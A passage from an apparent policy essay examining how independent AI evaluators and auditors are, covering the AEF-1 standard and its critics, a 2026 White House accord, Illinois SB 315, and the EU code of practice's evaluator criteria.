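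Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. The three also feared that the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. Whichever account is right, an auditor should ask for the written rules on what employees may tell an evaluator and whether they may do so without a manager present.

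### AEF-1 and its critics

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI, published a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025. Adan and colleagues summarise its main conditions. Evaluators need enough model access, computing power and time, and they must control the scope, methods and presentation of the results. The developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard.

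The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, adds conditions for evaluators who work inside a company. Developers should not own or govern the evaluators, pay them according to their findings, or retaliate against them. Developers may redact the evaluators' reports only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as privacy and security.

These conditions mainly concern ties to the developer. An evaluator could meet the ones Adan and colleagues list even if one employee wrote and rated every attack. But the letter also says that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer, which would exclude a company that sells it large amounts of training data. This would prevent one of the worst overlaps, writing the test and supplying the training data, when the same company does both.

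In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the Forum's members are too close to the industry. He points to shared donors and to people who have moved between AI companies, charities and evaluators. Some overlap is easy to confirm. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, so one of OpenAI's assessors leads the group that wrote the standard for assessors.

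People involved in the project responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, which he criticised in a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). He quotes a question from the AEF-1 checklist about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". An evaluator who left the developer last month, or who expects a job offer from it next month, can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

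In one of Bak-Coleman's examples, a member of the team that assessed Anthropic in the autumn was in talks with the company about a job, but the answer to the checklist question about simultaneous employment was still no. METR disclosed the talks elsowhere, as Bak-Coleman's links show, even though the checklist question hadn't asked about them. In another example, METR credited someone who had recently left OpenAI in its report evaluating the company, and the report's checklist did not mention the earlier job.

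Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 forbids control by the developer under test but not by its competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds shares in Goodfire, Goodfire would have to disclose them under AEF-1 but could continue assessing OpenAI. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

A tie of this kind doesn't prove that anyone softened or exaggerated a finding, but readers can't judge the risk unless they know about the tie. Asking about the past four years instead of the present would add very little work for an evaluator. The same form could include a question about whether anyone on the team has written training data for the model, since that role overlap matters even without a financial tie.

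### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They have since agreed to dates, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

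Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the accord does not define independence or set rules on who can be an auditor. Her company sells this kind of audit and would gain from stricter rules, but her objection is sound. OpenAI presents its embedded pilots as meeting its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but another company might meet the same commitments with a much narrower review.

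Desai also warns about a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then audits them. The accord doesn't rule out this role overlap in an outside firm. It promises separation only between the developer and its auditor, so a company could form its new internal safety team by the deadline and have that team attack the model, rate the answers and write the training data.

### The Illinois law and the EU code

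Illinois goes further with SB 315, a law that requires large developers of the most advanced models to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" (quoted in Charnock and colleagues). The requirement starts in 2028, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Developers must also publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

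The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with these requirements, which isn't the same as testing the model. If a developer's framework allows one team to attack, rate and train a model, an auditor could still find that the developer had followed it perfectly. The developer also hires its own auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. California has taken a different approach with SB 813, which lets the state recognise qualified independent evaluators but doesn't require developers to use them.

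The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses testing more directly. Developers that sign it must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. The EU's AI Office is now working out what "qualified" and "independent" should mean. In July 2026, it presented a proposed scoring system to experts from 19 organisations, and in October it published a report on the discussion. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says evaluators should have relevant expertise and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence.

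Two of the AI Office's criteria match IEEE's managerial and financial independence. An evaluator with both may still lack technical independence, for example because it uses the same attack datasets and model judge as the developer. The Office could cover role overlap by also scoring where an evaluator's attacks come from, who rates the answers, and whether any of those people or models helped train the system under test.
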